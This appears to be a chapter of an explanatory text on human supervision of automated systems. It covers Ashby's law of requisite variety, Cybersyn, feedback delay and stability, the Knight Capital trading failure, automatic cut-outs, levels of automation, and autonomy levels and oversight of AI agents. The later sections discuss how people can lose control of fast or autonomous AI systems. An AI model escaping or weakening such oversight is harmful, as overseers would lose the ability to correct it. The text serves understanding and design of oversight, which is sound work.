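### How a weak controller copes

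One of Ashby's exercises concerns a general who faces ten enemy divisions. Each division's manoeuvres have a variety of a million bits a day, ten million in all. The general's ten signallers can together bring him 576,000 bits a day, about 6 per cent of that total. He can dictate 360,000 bits of orders in a twelve-hour day, less than 4 per cent. By Ashby's law, he can't fully regulate the battle.

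Real generals and factory managers are all in this position. One way to cope is to filter incoming information, so that the controller hears only about differences that call for a different decision. The other is to amplify the controller's orders, so that a short order sets off much activity that the controller does not have to specify. Both depend on having a person or machine below the controller that can handle the remaining details.

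Ashby argues that if a regulator can cancel every disturbance, whoever sets its target controls the result completely without needing to know about the disturbances. In one of his exercises, a ship's wheel can take any of fifty positions each second, which comes to about 20,000 bits of information an hour. A captain who picks one of 360 headings once an hour supplies fewer than 9 bits. That is enough because the steersman chooses the wheel positions, and the captain remains in control only as long as the steersman can hold the heading despite the wind.

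The best-known large-scale attempt to apply these principles took place in Chile. Salvador Allende's socialist government was nationalising companies faster than it could find people to manage them, and in 1971 it brought in Stafford Beer, a British management consultant who had built a theory of organisations on Ashby's law. The project, Cybersyn, was to have four parts. Telex machines, which send typed messages over a wire, would connect the factories with Santiago. A computer program would check each factory's daily figures and report only those that departed from the expected pattern. A simulator would let planners try out policies. Officials would discuss what to do in an operations room with seven swivel chairs and screens around the walls.

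The program was a filter in the sense above. When a figure looked wrong, the factory heard about it first and had a set time to fix the problem before the warning went to the next level. Only problems a factory could not solve were supposed to reach the top.

The telex network came into regular use. The program processed figures from some of the factories, often too late to help much, and the simulator remained experimental. The team finished a prototype of the operations room but never ran the economy from it, and the military coup of September 1973 ended the project.

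In October 1972 truck owners went on strike and cut off much of Chile's transport. Officials used the telex network to find out where there were shortages, which roads were open and which trucks were still available, and to send instructions back. The network was the least sophisticated part of Cybersyn, but it was the part that helped. It let the government receive more information and send more instructions, while people at both ends filtered the information and made the decisions. It is hard to know how much the network affected the outcome, because the strike ended only after Allende had brought military officers into his cabinet.

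Opinions on Cybersyn still differ. Beer meant it to leave factories as much freedom as possible and to give workers a part in running them. Some newspapers at the time described it as a plan to run a country by computer, and later critics have objected that engineers and managers designed most of it, with little involvement from workers. The strike provides evidence for both sides, since the telexes passed information between people who could act on it locally and also carried orders from the centre. *Human Control and Autonomy in Cybernetic Systems* argues that cybernetics neither supports nor opposes freedom, and that such systems take on the beliefs of the organisations they serve. That fits Cybersyn fairly well, though the project ended too soon to show which use would have become dominant.

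### Setting goals as well as reaching them

Ashby's regulator receives its target from somebody else, and his law has no bearing on whether that target is sensible. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, include the choice of target in their definition of control. To be in control, a person must be able to set goals they have a plausible chance of attaining, and then attain them reliably. The goals must not be things that would happen anyway, so nobody controls the sunrise. Success also must not depend on luck, so a lottery winner was not in control of winning.

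They give four conditions:

| Condition | What it requires | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Goal setting | Setting goals, and changing them when circumstances change | A tourist refuses to leave a blocked route and misses the flight |
| A control loop | Sensing, deciding and intervening, over and over | A party relies on a poll from before a scandal |
| Requisite variety | Enough capacity to deal with disturbances | A heating system is too weak for a blizzard |
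| Goal alignment | Subordinate goals that serve the higher ones | A driver's aims conflict with the delivery company's |

In the third condition, Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system could do from what it will do. A heater big enough to warm a house may still leave it cold if somebody has set it never to run at full power. Only the responses that a controller will actually use count towards requisite variety. This matters for human supervisors, who may have a button that their employer discourages them from pressing.

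The third and fourth conditions can also conflict. Rules that keep subordinates in line with a higher goal usually leave them fewer ways to respond to unexpected events. For example, General Electric's locked controls at Lynn could leave a machine idle all night.

Chin and colleagues use their conditions to describe an overseer who is bound to fail. The overseer must supervise an assembly process that is too complicated for one person to follow. Faced with too much information and too many options, the overseer cannot decide and does nothing, and the process continues as if nobody were there. No part has broken down, but the failure was predictable because the designer gave the overseer a task beyond human capacity.

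The conditions also show how people could lose control without any machine taking it from them. Chin and colleagues mention courts flooded with fake evidence made with AI. The software has no power over the judges, but it increases the variety of what they have to deal with while their capacity stays the same.

The weakness of this account is its breadth. It is supposed to cover truck drivers, governments and the whole field of mathematics, and it leaves the meaning of "plausible" and "reliable" to whoever sets the goal, so two people could agree on all the facts about a supervisor and still disagree about whether she is in control. Chin and colleagues accept that the conditions overlap, so that the same failure can count as bad deciding or as misaligned goals. They also cite Conant and Ashby's theorem to support the claim that a decision-maker needs a good model of its environment, but the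 theorem doesn't show this. Their examples illustrate the four conditions but don't test them, and I would use the conditions as a checklist rather than a testable theory.

### Do the laws predict anything about real supervisors?

Ashby's law can't turn out to be wrong either, because it is a statement about how things can be arranged in a table. Ashby wrote that it "owes nothing to experiment", and no new invention could overturn it. But someone could be wrong to claim that a real job matches a particular table.

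Somebody has to judge which differences matter before filling in the table and counting outcomes, and the law does not supply that judgement. The steersman with corrections of 0, 2, 4 and 6 degrees always ends up either on course or 1 degree off. These are two outcomes, and his control is incomplete, if the captain cares about single degrees, but the same results count as one outcome, and his control is perfect, if anything within a degree is good enough. For a person watching over a power station or a hospital ward, deciding which differences matter is most of the difficulty.

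Ashby applied the law to very large systems. He wrote that Hitler's control over Germany, in the sense of regulation, amounted to only "1 man-power". He added that the future would have to test whether this was true, and that the claim's chief virtue for the moment was that it was exact. It is hard to see what observation would settle it, because a dictator works through an organisation and one would have to decide how much of the organisation's activity counts as his. Berrisford (2019), in *Ashby's law of requisite variety*, considers such applications to institutions and nations "more art than science". The same caution applies to AI agents. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, state the law for agents in its stronger form, which does not allow for different disturbances having the same effect.

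The statistician Cosma Shalizi made the general case against cybernetics in an online notebook he began in the 1990s. He argued that control in animals works quite differently in detail from control in machines, and that neither is much like control in societies. In his view, they share only general ideas such as "feedback" and "you must have an information channel", which the separate sciences had already absorbed. But on his page about Ashby, he describes requisite variety as a very simple theorem with "truly profound consequences".

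A supervisor needs signals that distinguish between faults requiring different repairs. If the same lamp lights up for two such faults and there is no other sign, even a skilled and careful supervisor will sometimes make the wrong repair. An engineer can find this problem in the drawings before anyone builds the machine. But the drawings will not show whether the supervisor will be looking at the lamp at four in the morning, or whether he will believe it after twenty false alarms. Finding that out takes experiments with people.

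Even the simple predictions are useful only if designers make them. In 2021 Shalizi revisited his notebook and decided he had been a little harsh. He had assumed that everyone who needed the idea of a working feedback channel already had it, which he now called "overly optimistic".

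## What happens when the machine acts faster than the person can respond?

A feedback channel can deliver accurate information too late. Suppose a gust turns a ship 8 degrees right of its course, and once a minute the steersman turns it back by the error his compass shows. If the compass reading is current, his first correction puts the ship back on course. If the reading is two minutes old, he keeps correcting an error he has already removed, and the ship swings past its course to the left. The table shows how many degrees the ship is off course, with negative numbers for errors to the left.

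| Minutes after the gust | No correction | Full correction, reading two minutes old | Quarter correction, reading two minutes old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | −8 | 4 |
| 6 | 8 | −16 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | −1 |
| 10 | 8 | 32 | −1 |

After ten minutes, a steersman who did nothing is 8 degrees off course. One who corrects for the full error shown by a delayed reading is 32 degrees off, and his swings are still growing. Late feedback is worse than none if he reacts to it as though it were current. The steersman in the last column has the same delayed reading but corrects for only a quarter of the error it shows, and he ends up 1 degree off.

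How much delay is acceptable depends on the speed of the machine. O'Brien (1996), in *Task-level Control for Networked Telerobotics*, gives the example of a two-second delay, which hardly matters if a robot takes half a minute to respond to a command but is overwhelming if it responds in half a second.

### The person as a component

A person takes roughly a quarter of a second to see an error and start moving a hand, so the response is late even when the information arrives on time. In the 1940s the British engineer Arnold Tustin studied gunners who steered a power-driven gun, and treated the gunner as a component of the control loop. The kind of equation that engineers used for motors described most of what the gunner did, and Tustin called the rest the "remnant".

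In the 1960s the American engineer Duane McRuer and his colleagues measured how pilots corrected errors on a display while flying different simulated aircraft. The pilots changed their own behaviour to suit the aircraft. They anticipated more if it was sluggish and smoothed their movements if it responded at once. As a result, pilot and aircraft together behaved in much the same way whichever aircraft it was, at least for the range of movements that decides whether the loop is stable. McRuer's description of this combined behaviour is the crossover model. In its simplest form, it has the person reduce the error at a rate that depends on how big the error was a moment ago:

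speed of correction now = K × (error τ seconds ago)

Here τ (tau) is the total delay and K is the strength of the response. If K is 2 per second and the error was 10 centimetres, the person is now closing the gap at 20 centimetres a second.

We can find out when this loop becomes unstable by considering an error that swings steadily from one side to the other and back. Engineers measure how fast it swings, ω (omega), in radians per second, where one full swing is 2π radians, or about 6.3.

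The corrections have longer to add up in a slow swing before the error changes sides. At frequency ω, they add up to K/ω times the size of the error, so they are as large as the error when ω equals K, the crossover frequency.

The timing matters as well. Even without a delay, the accumulated correction runs a quarter of a swing (π/2 radians) behind the error, because it keeps growing until the error is back to zero. The delay puts it another ω × τ radians behind. Once it is half a swing late (π radians), it pushes in the same direction as the error instead of against it. This happens when

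π/2 + ω × τ = π

ω × τ = π/2

If the corrections are smaller than the error at that value of ω, the swings die away. If they are larger, each swing is bigger than the last. The corrections are smaller as long as K is less than ω, so the loop is stable only if

crossover frequency × delay < π/2 (about 1.57)

A full swing at the crossover frequency must take at least four times as long as the delay. A delay of 0.25 seconds therefore limits the crossover frequency to about 6.3 radians per second, or one swing every second, while a delay of 3.5 seconds limits it to about 0.45 radians per second, or one swing every 14 seconds.

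A person steering has to stay well below these limits. They can close a gap without overshooting only if the product is less than about 0.37. For a gap of 10 centimetres, a person with a delay of 0.25 seconds can start at nearly 15 centimetres a second, but a person with a delay of 3.5 seconds can start at only about 1 centimetre a second.

An operator can stay below the limit and still make the motion worse. Suppose a current pushes an underwater vehicle from side to side once every ten seconds. By the same equation, an operator with a quarter-second delay and a crossover frequency of 3 reduces the wobble to about a fifth of what it would be without steering. An operator with a delay of 3.5 seconds and a crossover frequency of 0.3 makes it about 50% larger, even though the loop is stable.

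The model describes continuous correction of unpredictable errors, but people can steer in other ways. A driver who sees a bend coming can turn the wheel before an error occurs. A person can also stop correcting continuously.

### Moving and waiting

In the early 1960s Thomas Sheridan and William Ferrell, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked whether somebody on Earth could operate a mechanical arm on the Moon. Axios' *Creating robots that think for themselves* (2019) notes that light takes nearly three seconds to get there and back, and that the control signal takes even longer. Some people had thought the delay would make the work impossible.

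In the experiment that Sheridan and Ferrell published in 1963, an operator had to grasp a small block with an arm that could move in two directions. The operator could see the arm clearly, but it responded up to 3.2 seconds late. People managed the task by making a move without feedback, waiting until the arm had caught up, and then making the next move. This avoids the steersman's mistake, because each correction responds to an error that still exists. The price is time. In a simplified version of the formula that *A Brief Survey of Telerobotic Time Delay Mitigation* gives for their work:

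completion time = time without delay + number of waits × (delay + reaction time)

A job that takes 5 seconds without a delay will take about 49 seconds with a 3.5-second delay if the operator has to wait 12 times and needs 0.2 seconds to react each time. Ferrell reported in 1965 that the number of waits rose with the logarithm of the distance divided by the permitted error, so each halving of the permitted error added the same number of waits.

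Ferrell's arm could only move in two directions and grip. In *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, a master's thesis that Sheridan supervised, Black (1970) tried an arm that copied all the movements of the operator's own arm and hand. Black recorded the camera's picture on one video recorder and played the same tape back on a second. The tape ran at 7.5 inches a second and had 26.25 inches to travel between the two, so the picture was 3.5 seconds old.

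Three students stacked two blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another, and lowered a plate with a hole in it over a peg. Each task had an easy version and a hard one. The half-inch peg, for example, went into a hole either an inch or five-eighths of an inch wide. Black surrounded the students with black drapes and played noise through their headphones so that they could rely only on the screen. Each student did every version ten times with the delay and ten times without it, for a total of 360 trials.

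All three students moved and waited, though nobody had told them to. In all six versions, the work took roughly ten times as long with the delayed picture, so a five-second job took about fifty seconds. Black thought the factor of ten was a coincidence of the delay he had chosen. More generally, the average time rose in a straight line with the number of waits, as Ferrell had found.

The delay caused the most trouble in the most precise work. The size of the hole made little difference to how long the students took to position the plate over the peg with a live picture, but the smaller hole took significantly longer when the picture was delayed. The students also had trouble keeping still for 3.5 seconds, because even breathing could move the arm out of a good position. Black recommended a brake to hold the arm in place during the wait.

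Only three students took part, and their wooden blocks stayed still while they waited. *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency* describes what happens when people cannot pause. When delays exceeded about 1.5 seconds, people following a path began to alternate between moving and pausing, which kept them accurate but slowed them down. When the experimenters then imposed a pace that made pausing impossible, accuracy tended to fall substantially, and some people could not finish within the 90 seconds allowed.

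In surgery, much shorter delays matter because the patient breathes and bleeds. *Maximum acceptable communication delay for the realization of telesurgery* reports a test in which 34 people of varying experience used a surgical robot in moving surroundings. They were slower with a delay of 70 milliseconds than with none, and their times kept rising beyond 100 milliseconds. Skill can make up for some delay, at least at this scale, since people with experience of robotic surgery did at least as well with a delay of 100 milliseconds as less experienced people did with none.

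### Sending the goal instead of the movements

In 1967 Ferrell and Sheridan proposed giving the distant arm enough sensing and control to do part of the job by itself. This was the beginning of supervisory control. In an example from Axios, the operator tells the arm to pick up the rock instead of telling it to go forward two inches, down four inches and grip.

The signal still takes as long to arrive, but the fast loop no longer includes that delay. If the arm's own sensors and motors respond within 0.02 seconds, its inner loop can have a crossover frequency of up to about 78 radians per second. The operator's outer loop is still 3.5 seconds late, but this matters little if the arm needs a new goal only every few minutes. If the arm can carry out the whole job from one command, the operator waits for a report once instead of twelve times.

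In *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, Sheridan describes a supervisor who sends the machine goals, constraints, plans, and instructions for what to do if something goes wrong. The machine reports what it has done and what difficulties it has met, and sends raw sensor data if the supervisor asks for it. He adds that this arrangement is useful even when the signal arrives without delay, because a robot arm may have to react sooner than any distant person could to avoid a collision or keep hold of a slipping object.

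Prony divided judgement from execution to get through a huge amount of arithmetic, and Taylor did it to cut costs and get obedience. Ferrell and Sheridan did it because signals cannot travel faster than light, so control of a distant machine is always delayed. But the machine then takes over some judgement as well as execution. An arm that picks up a rock by itself has to determine where to grip it and when the grip is firm enough, which the operator used to decide. Designers have to choose how many such decisions to hand over.

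An early test at MIT gave supervisory control only modest support. McCandlish (1967), in *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, had operators use a pair of simulated fingers on a computer screen to put a block into a hole. They could switch on three automatic routines, which gripped and lifted the block, searched for the hole, and set the block down. While a routine ran, the computer ignored the operator's direct commands, but the operator could switch the routine off. The routines had some advantages when the task was hard to do directly, but they took more training, and they relieved the strain of watching more than they shortened the job. McCandlish reported anecdotally that operators wanted to see something while a routine ran, to reassure themselves that it was doing what they had intended.

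Other early results with delays were also poor, according to O'Brien, and making the method succeed took considerable experimental work. Sheridan eventually concluded that a delay is acceptable if each command completes a large enough part of the job, disturbances are slow, and the machine is trustworthy. Designers can work on the first and last conditions, but they often can't control how quickly the surroundings change.

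### Two time scales

The delay in these experiments came from distance. A machine in the same room can be just as hard to control if it works much faster than the people in charge of it. Wiener argued in 1960 that speed alone can put a machine beyond people's control, even if it is no more intelligent than they are. People can still criticise the machine's actions, but it may have finished by the time they understand them. He compared this to a driver who sees a wall and brakes too late to avoid hitting it. He thought our understanding of our machines would have to keep up with their performance to prevent disasters.

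Wiener also used the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who makes a broom carry water and almost drowns before his master comes back. Wiener pointed out that even if there had been a spell for stopping the broom, the boy might have drowned before he found it in his master's library.

The machines in Wiener's bottle factory can outpace their owner without being especially fast, because he learns about unsold stock so late. If he adjusts production according to the unsold stock he had six months ago, the stability limit applies to him too. If he reacts too strongly, he will alternate between having too many bottles and too few. At the limit, each full cycle takes four times the delay, or two years.

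### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital was in much the same position as the apprentice. The official account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets. Knight's automatic router split each customer's order into smaller orders and sent them to the market. The router was a simple feedback loop, because it counted the shares already traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete.

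The router's program still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight's programmers moved the counter to another part of the program and never retested the old function afterwards. In July 2012 a technician installing new code missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked. On that server, a new type of order set off the old function. Because the feedback loop was now open, the function didn't register that orders had already been filled and kept sending more to the market.

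In about 45 minutes, Knight Capital's trading system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second. The company lost more than $460 million, about $10 million a minute, and nearly went bankrupt.

Knight's staff had to find the fault while the router went on trading, and they had no written procedure for such an emergency. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. This made things worse, because the old function then started up on those servers too. The program that displayed the firm's positions did not raise an alarm or show the limits, and its figures were late and inaccurate when trading was heavy. Like the steersman with the old compass reading, the staff were making full-sized corrections based on out-of-date information.

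But speed was only part of the problem. At 8:01 that morning, Knight's computers began sending staff automatic emails that mentioned an error in the router, and they sent 97 before the market opened almost an hour and a half later. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and its staff did not usually read them. Staff had time to act on the information, but nobody had the job of looking at it. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the charges, in the first case under a rule meant to prevent this kind of failure.

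### Judging in advance

If people will be too slow to respond, someone has to make the judgements beforehand. The rule that Knight broke requires this. According to Mondaq, brokers must have controls that deal with erroneous orders, duplicate orders, and orders that exceed preset credit and capital thresholds.

Knight had set such a limit, $2 million, for the account where the unwanted shares were piling up, but had not connected it to anything that could stop the trading. By the end, the router had bought about $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold about $3.15 billion of others. Together, these trades averaged almost $2.5 million a second, so an automatic $2 million limit might have stopped the router within about a second.

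Somebody has to choose a limit in advance, without knowing what conditions the machine will face. If the limit is too low, it blocks legitimate business and staff will be tempted to raise it or switch it off, but if it is too high, it lets a lot of damage through. A limit also protects only against what it measures. The bottle factory could stay within every limit on temperature, speed and cost while unsold bottles piled up, unless the owner had also set a limit on stock.

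An automatic cut-out can react to a machine's behaviour as well as to a total. The law firm WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* concluded from the order that brokers need controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally. Exchanges have cut-outs too. On 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed within minutes, an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the main stock-index future for five seconds. The staff of the two market regulators reported that selling pressure eased during the pause and that prices then steadied and began to recover. Five seconds is hardly long enough for a person to work out what is happening, so the pause did not depend on anyone's judgement at the time.

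The designer of a cut-out still has to define aberrant behaviour in advance, usually from past faults. On 24 August 2015, another day of sharp falls, similar rules for individual securities stopped trading 1,278 times in 471 stocks and funds. Each halt followed its rule, but a fund is hard to price when some of the shares it holds have stopped trading. The designers were writing a rule for one stock at a time and had little reason to consider what would happen if hundreds halted together.

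One advantage of slowing the machine down is that nobody has to foresee a particular fault. People also find a slow machine easier to handle than a delayed one. In *Effects of Onset Latency and Robot Speed Delays on Mimicry-Control Teleoperation*, Rakita, Mutlu and Gleicher (2020) had people tidy up toys, stir in a cake pan and trace letters with a robot arm, which they guided by moving their own arms. In some trials the robot started 250 to 750 milliseconds late. In others it started at once but moved more slowly, by an amount meant to cause a similar lag. People quickly learned to guide the slow robot, but found no good way of dealing with the late one. With the slow robot, they could see straight away that it was moving and in which direction.

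Slowness has drawbacks, however. Axios observes that moving very slowly is fine for picking up a rock on the Moon but not that great for building a structure there. Setting a speed limit also means judging in advance that nothing will need a faster response. That judgement is wrong if the arm drops what it is holding. The limit is also hard to keep to if rivals are faster, as in share trading.

The remaining remedy is to make actions reversible, so that a late correction can still help. One way is to rehearse on a simulator. Sheridan describes one that lets an operator in space try out commands as often as necessary before sending them to the real machine. A related display draws the arm's predicted position over the delayed picture, which spares the operator several rounds of moving and waiting. But O'Brien points out that a simulation contains only what somebody programmed into it, so the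 real surroundings can still surprise the operator.

Outside a simulator, someone has to decide beforehand which actions people will be able to undo, and whether an action can be undone can depend on what others do in the meantime. Knight could sell the shares it had bought, but its orders had moved the prices, and the people on the other side of the trades had no reason to give the money back. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled the trades in only six stocks. Knight had to undo the rest by trading in the opposite direction, which is largely how it lost the $460 million.

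## How can the work be divided between a supervisor and an automatic system?

When Ferrell and Sheridan gave the remote arm its own control loop, they also changed the operator's job from moving the arm to giving it instructions and monitoring it.

### The supervisor's job

In *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, a survey whose history ends in 1985, Sheridan (2020) divides the supervisor's job into stages. The supervisor plans the task, teaches the plan to the computer, monitors the computer as it carries out the plan, and intervenes if something goes wrong, which includes diagnosing the fault. Afterwards the supervisor learns from what happened.

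Teaching is the least familiar of these. In the late 1970s, Sheridan's laboratory at MIT was developing a system that let an operator teach a mechanical arm to unscrew a nut. The operator placed the arm on the nut, pressed a button to record the position, and then recorded a grip and a half turn. After the half turn, the arm pulled briefly on the nut. If the pull met more than a certain force, the nut was still on its thread, so the arm moved back, let go and started again. Otherwise, the nut was free and the operator got control back. The operator could also take control at any time by pulling on the control stick.

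The arm applied the test, but the operator had made the judgement by choosing how much force meant "still attached". Monitoring and intervening form a feedback loop that can correct the task in progress. Learning forms a slower loop because it can only correct the next plan.

Sheridan expected the list to change. AI researchers were already trying to automate planning, and he thought the last role left to people might be deciding what is good, which nobody he knew believed a computer could do.

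### Ten levels and four functions

A designer can hand over more or less of this job. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, were concerned with vehicles that work in deep water. Human divers were reaching their limits there, but nobody knew how to build a robot that could replace them completely. Sheridan and Verplank described ten intermediate steps, which Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, lists roughly as follows:

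| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and does everything |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options down to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Carries out its suggestion unless the person vetoes it within a limited time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
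| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the program selects the event for reporting |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts without regard to the person |

The person's authority shrinks from level 1 to level 6. From level 7 on, the computer acts without the person's approval, and it is mainly the feedback that shrinks. The scale therefore combines authority and feedback, which a designer could vary separately.

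Levels of automation describe a single decision, but an automatic system does more than decide. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The designer sets a separate level for each function. The first consideration is the effect on people, including their workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. The second is how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong decision could do.

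### One drone, three arrangements

Suppose a company uses a drone to photograph a power line so that an engineer can find cracked insulators, the parts that keep the live wire away from the pylon. In this invented example, the drone takes one photograph of each of 2,000 insulators, 20 of which are cracked. The company could divide the work in at least three ways.

| Function | Flying by hand | Approving repairs | Vetoing repairs |
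|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Engineer steers the drone and aims the camera | Drone flies the route and takes the pictures | Drone flies the route and takes the pictures |
| Analysing it | Engineer looks for cracks | Software flags suspicious pictures | Software flags suspicious pictures |
| Choosing an action | Engineer decides what to repair | Software proposes repairs and waits for approval | Software orders repairs unless the engineer cancels within an hour |
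| Carrying it out | Engineer books the repair crew | Software books the crew | Software books the crew |

An engineer who flies the drone by hand decides where to look, how close to go, what counts as a crack and which cracks need repair. Her feedback is live video, so she can retake a blurred picture. She also sees things nobody asked her to look for, like a tree growing towards the wire. The drone automatically steadies itself against gusts. Niemeyer, Preusche and colleagues, in *Telerobotics*, call this arrangement shared control, because the machine's movement depends on both the person's commands and its own sensors. The other two arrangements are supervisory control.

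The engineer sees far fewer pictures when she only approves repairs. Suppose the software flags 60 of 2,000 pictures, of which 18 show cracks and 42 show dirt or shadows. She can reject the 42 false alarms, but the software doesn't show her the two cracks it missed. If she checks 100 of the other 1,940 pictures at random, she has only about a one in ten chance of finding either one. She therefore has full authority over every repair but gets almost no feedback about those the software failed to propose.

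This arrangement is level 5 on the original scale because the software waits for her approval, but that rating describes only the choice of repairs. The analysis is closer to level 8, since the software sets aside 1,940 pictures and she sees them only if she asks. The four-function scheme shows this difference, which is probably its greatest advantage over the single scale.

With a veto, the engineer gets a message about each repair order and has an hour to cancel it. Later she gets the crew's report of what they found on the pylon. Before the season starts, she can also set how long a crack must be for the software to order a repair. If she is in meetings all day, the crew makes 42 wasted trips, whereas under the approval arrangement 18 cracked insulators would stay on the line.

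### Are there really levels?

Shneiderman (2020) objects to treating autonomy as a single quantity that a designer can turn up or down. He plots automation and human control on separate axes and argues that designers should aim for high levels of both. The hand-flown drone supports his argument, because its automation increases the engineer's control. The drone holds itself steady in the wind, so she can aim the camera more precisely than if she also had to fight the gusts.

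Several airlines ran into a similar problem after giving their pilots a simple ranking of levels of automation, according to a report for the American aviation regulator quoted in Jamieson and Skraaning's *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions independently, in combinations that have no natural order. The airlines concluded that the ranking "assumed a linear hierarchy that does not exist", and rewrote their policies to let pilots use whatever combination suited the situation.

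Critics also object that the scales assign each task to either the person or the machine, although the two often depend on each other while doing the same task. Cummings gives the example of the airliner that came down in the Hudson River in 2009 after losing both engines. The captain decided to land on the water instead of trying to reach an airport. The flight computers helped keep the plane trimmed and at a good gliding speed, which is hard to do by hand. A safe landing depended on both his choice of where to land and the quality of the glide.

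The third objection is to substitution, the idea that a machine can take over a task and leave everything else unchanged. The idea goes back to a list of what people do better and what machines do better, which an American committee drew up in 1951 before designing a national air traffic control system. Engineers can easily read such a list as instructions for replacing people item by item. In mining, automatic trucks followed their routes so exactly that they wore ruts into the roads, which made driving difficult for people in other vehicles. According to Cummings, engineers had to program some variation into the trucks' paths. Human drivers had provided that variation without anyone counting it as part of the job. Similarly, a company that automates the drone's flight loses the engineer's chance to notice the tree.

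Parasuraman and colleagues wrote that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", so the objection applies more to how engineers use the scheme than to what its inventors believed. Still, choosing a level for each function does not let a designer predict what the change will be. In *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction*, Schrills and Franke (2026) argue that function-allocation models in general can describe a system's design but do not show how it will affect people's behaviour.

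### The case for keeping the levels

Cummings defends the scales as design aids. She writes that they gave engineers with no training in human behaviour a way to picture their options and a language for arguing about them, and that nobody intended them as rigid criteria. People still use such scales. The car industry has its own levels of driving automation, and *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) relates its categories to the ten levels of 1978. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argues that simplifying the model in some respects and elaborating it in others can answer some of the doubts about its value to designers.

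But Parasuraman and colleagues had promised both a vocabulary and "an objective basis for deciding" which functions to automate and how far, which requires predicting how people will perform at each level. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study nuclear plant operators in realistic simulators, found little evidence that such predictions hold outside simple laboratory tasks. They even doubt that the levels help people talk about design. At a 2014 workshop on automating oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone there found the levels useful, and nobody said yes. This is weak evidence, because it comes from a single workshop and drilling engineers may have unusual needs. The defence seems sound when the levels are used to describe a design that somebody already has in mind, but weak when they are used to choose between two designs.

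Cummings came to prefer another guide, based on the kind of thinking a task requires and how uncertain its surroundings are. Machines do well at practised skills and fixed rules if their sensors are reliable, but people do better in unfamiliar situations that require knowledge or experience. For the drone, this suggests automating the hovering first, then the route, and leaving the engineer to judge any strange mark on an insulator, though it doesn't ensure that the engineer will see the mark.

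### A gate or a switch

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, accept that the ten levels rank machines by increasing authority, but argue that the ranking hides a difference in kind between levels 5 and 6. They call approval at level 5 constitutive, because the process cannot produce its output without the person's contribution. They call the veto at level 6 corrective, because the process produces an output by default and the person can only prevent, change or override it. They compare the person to a gate at level 5 and a switch at level 6.

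These definitions give "in the loop" and "on the loop" stricter meanings, which can be tested by removing the person and seeing whether the output still appears. If the engineer is in meetings all day, repairs stop under the approval arrangement but continue under the veto arrangement, even though she might make the same decisions under both on a normal day.

Corrective involvement can happen at three times. The engineer can cancel an order before the crew leaves. She can read the crew's reports at the end of the month and have the software adjusted, which improves later repairs but not that month's. Or she can set limits in advance, such as the minimum length of a crack. Baum and Laux count setting limits as involvement only if she can revise them after seeing how they work; otherwise, they consider it part of the design. They think this form of involvement may remain possible for AI agents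 that act too fast, or on too large a scale, for anyone to check each action.

Baum and Laux point out that the answer to the test depends on how one defines the process, just as a driver using cruise control is in the loop for steering but on the loop for speed. If the process is ordering repairs, the engineer who approves them is a gate. If it is deciding what to do about each of the 2,000 insulators, she isn't, because the software leaves 1,940 of them alone without her input. The company could truthfully say that an engineer approves every repair, even though nobody approves the decisions not to repair.

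A person can be a gate without judging anything. Someone who clicks "approve" on every proposal without reading it is still a necessary part of the process. Baum and Laux therefore reserve the word "overseer" for a person who is prepared and able to monitor the system and intervene, and they argue that a good switch can protect people better than a careless gate. Their distinction between gates and switches shows where a person's decision enters the process, which the ten levels leave unclear, but it doesn't show how good the decision is.

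### From operator to observer

AI agents raise a further difficulty for the older scales, because an agent may plan a task, ask questions about it and change the plan halfway through. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define an agent's autonomy as how far its designers meant it to work without user involvement. They name each of their five levels after the user's role. As an example, they imagine a user who wants to understand how generative AI has affected the American economy.

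| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches and summarises reports on request | Plan and direct all the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and does its share of the tasks | Edit the plan and take over any task |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for advice and preferences | Comment, pause the work and request changes, but perhaps not take over |
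| 4 | Approver | Works alone except when it is stuck or needs permission | Supply a password, or approve or refuse an action |
| 5 | Observer | Produces the whole report | Read the log and use an emergency off-switch |

The agent has the same AI model, the same tools and the same request at every level. Feng and colleagues use this to argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. Designers can require a very capable agent to ask before every step, or let a much weaker one run unattended if its task is simple. Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from what an agent's tools allow it to do. A program that can only use a calculator but runs all day without supervision has high autonomy and very little power to affect anything else.

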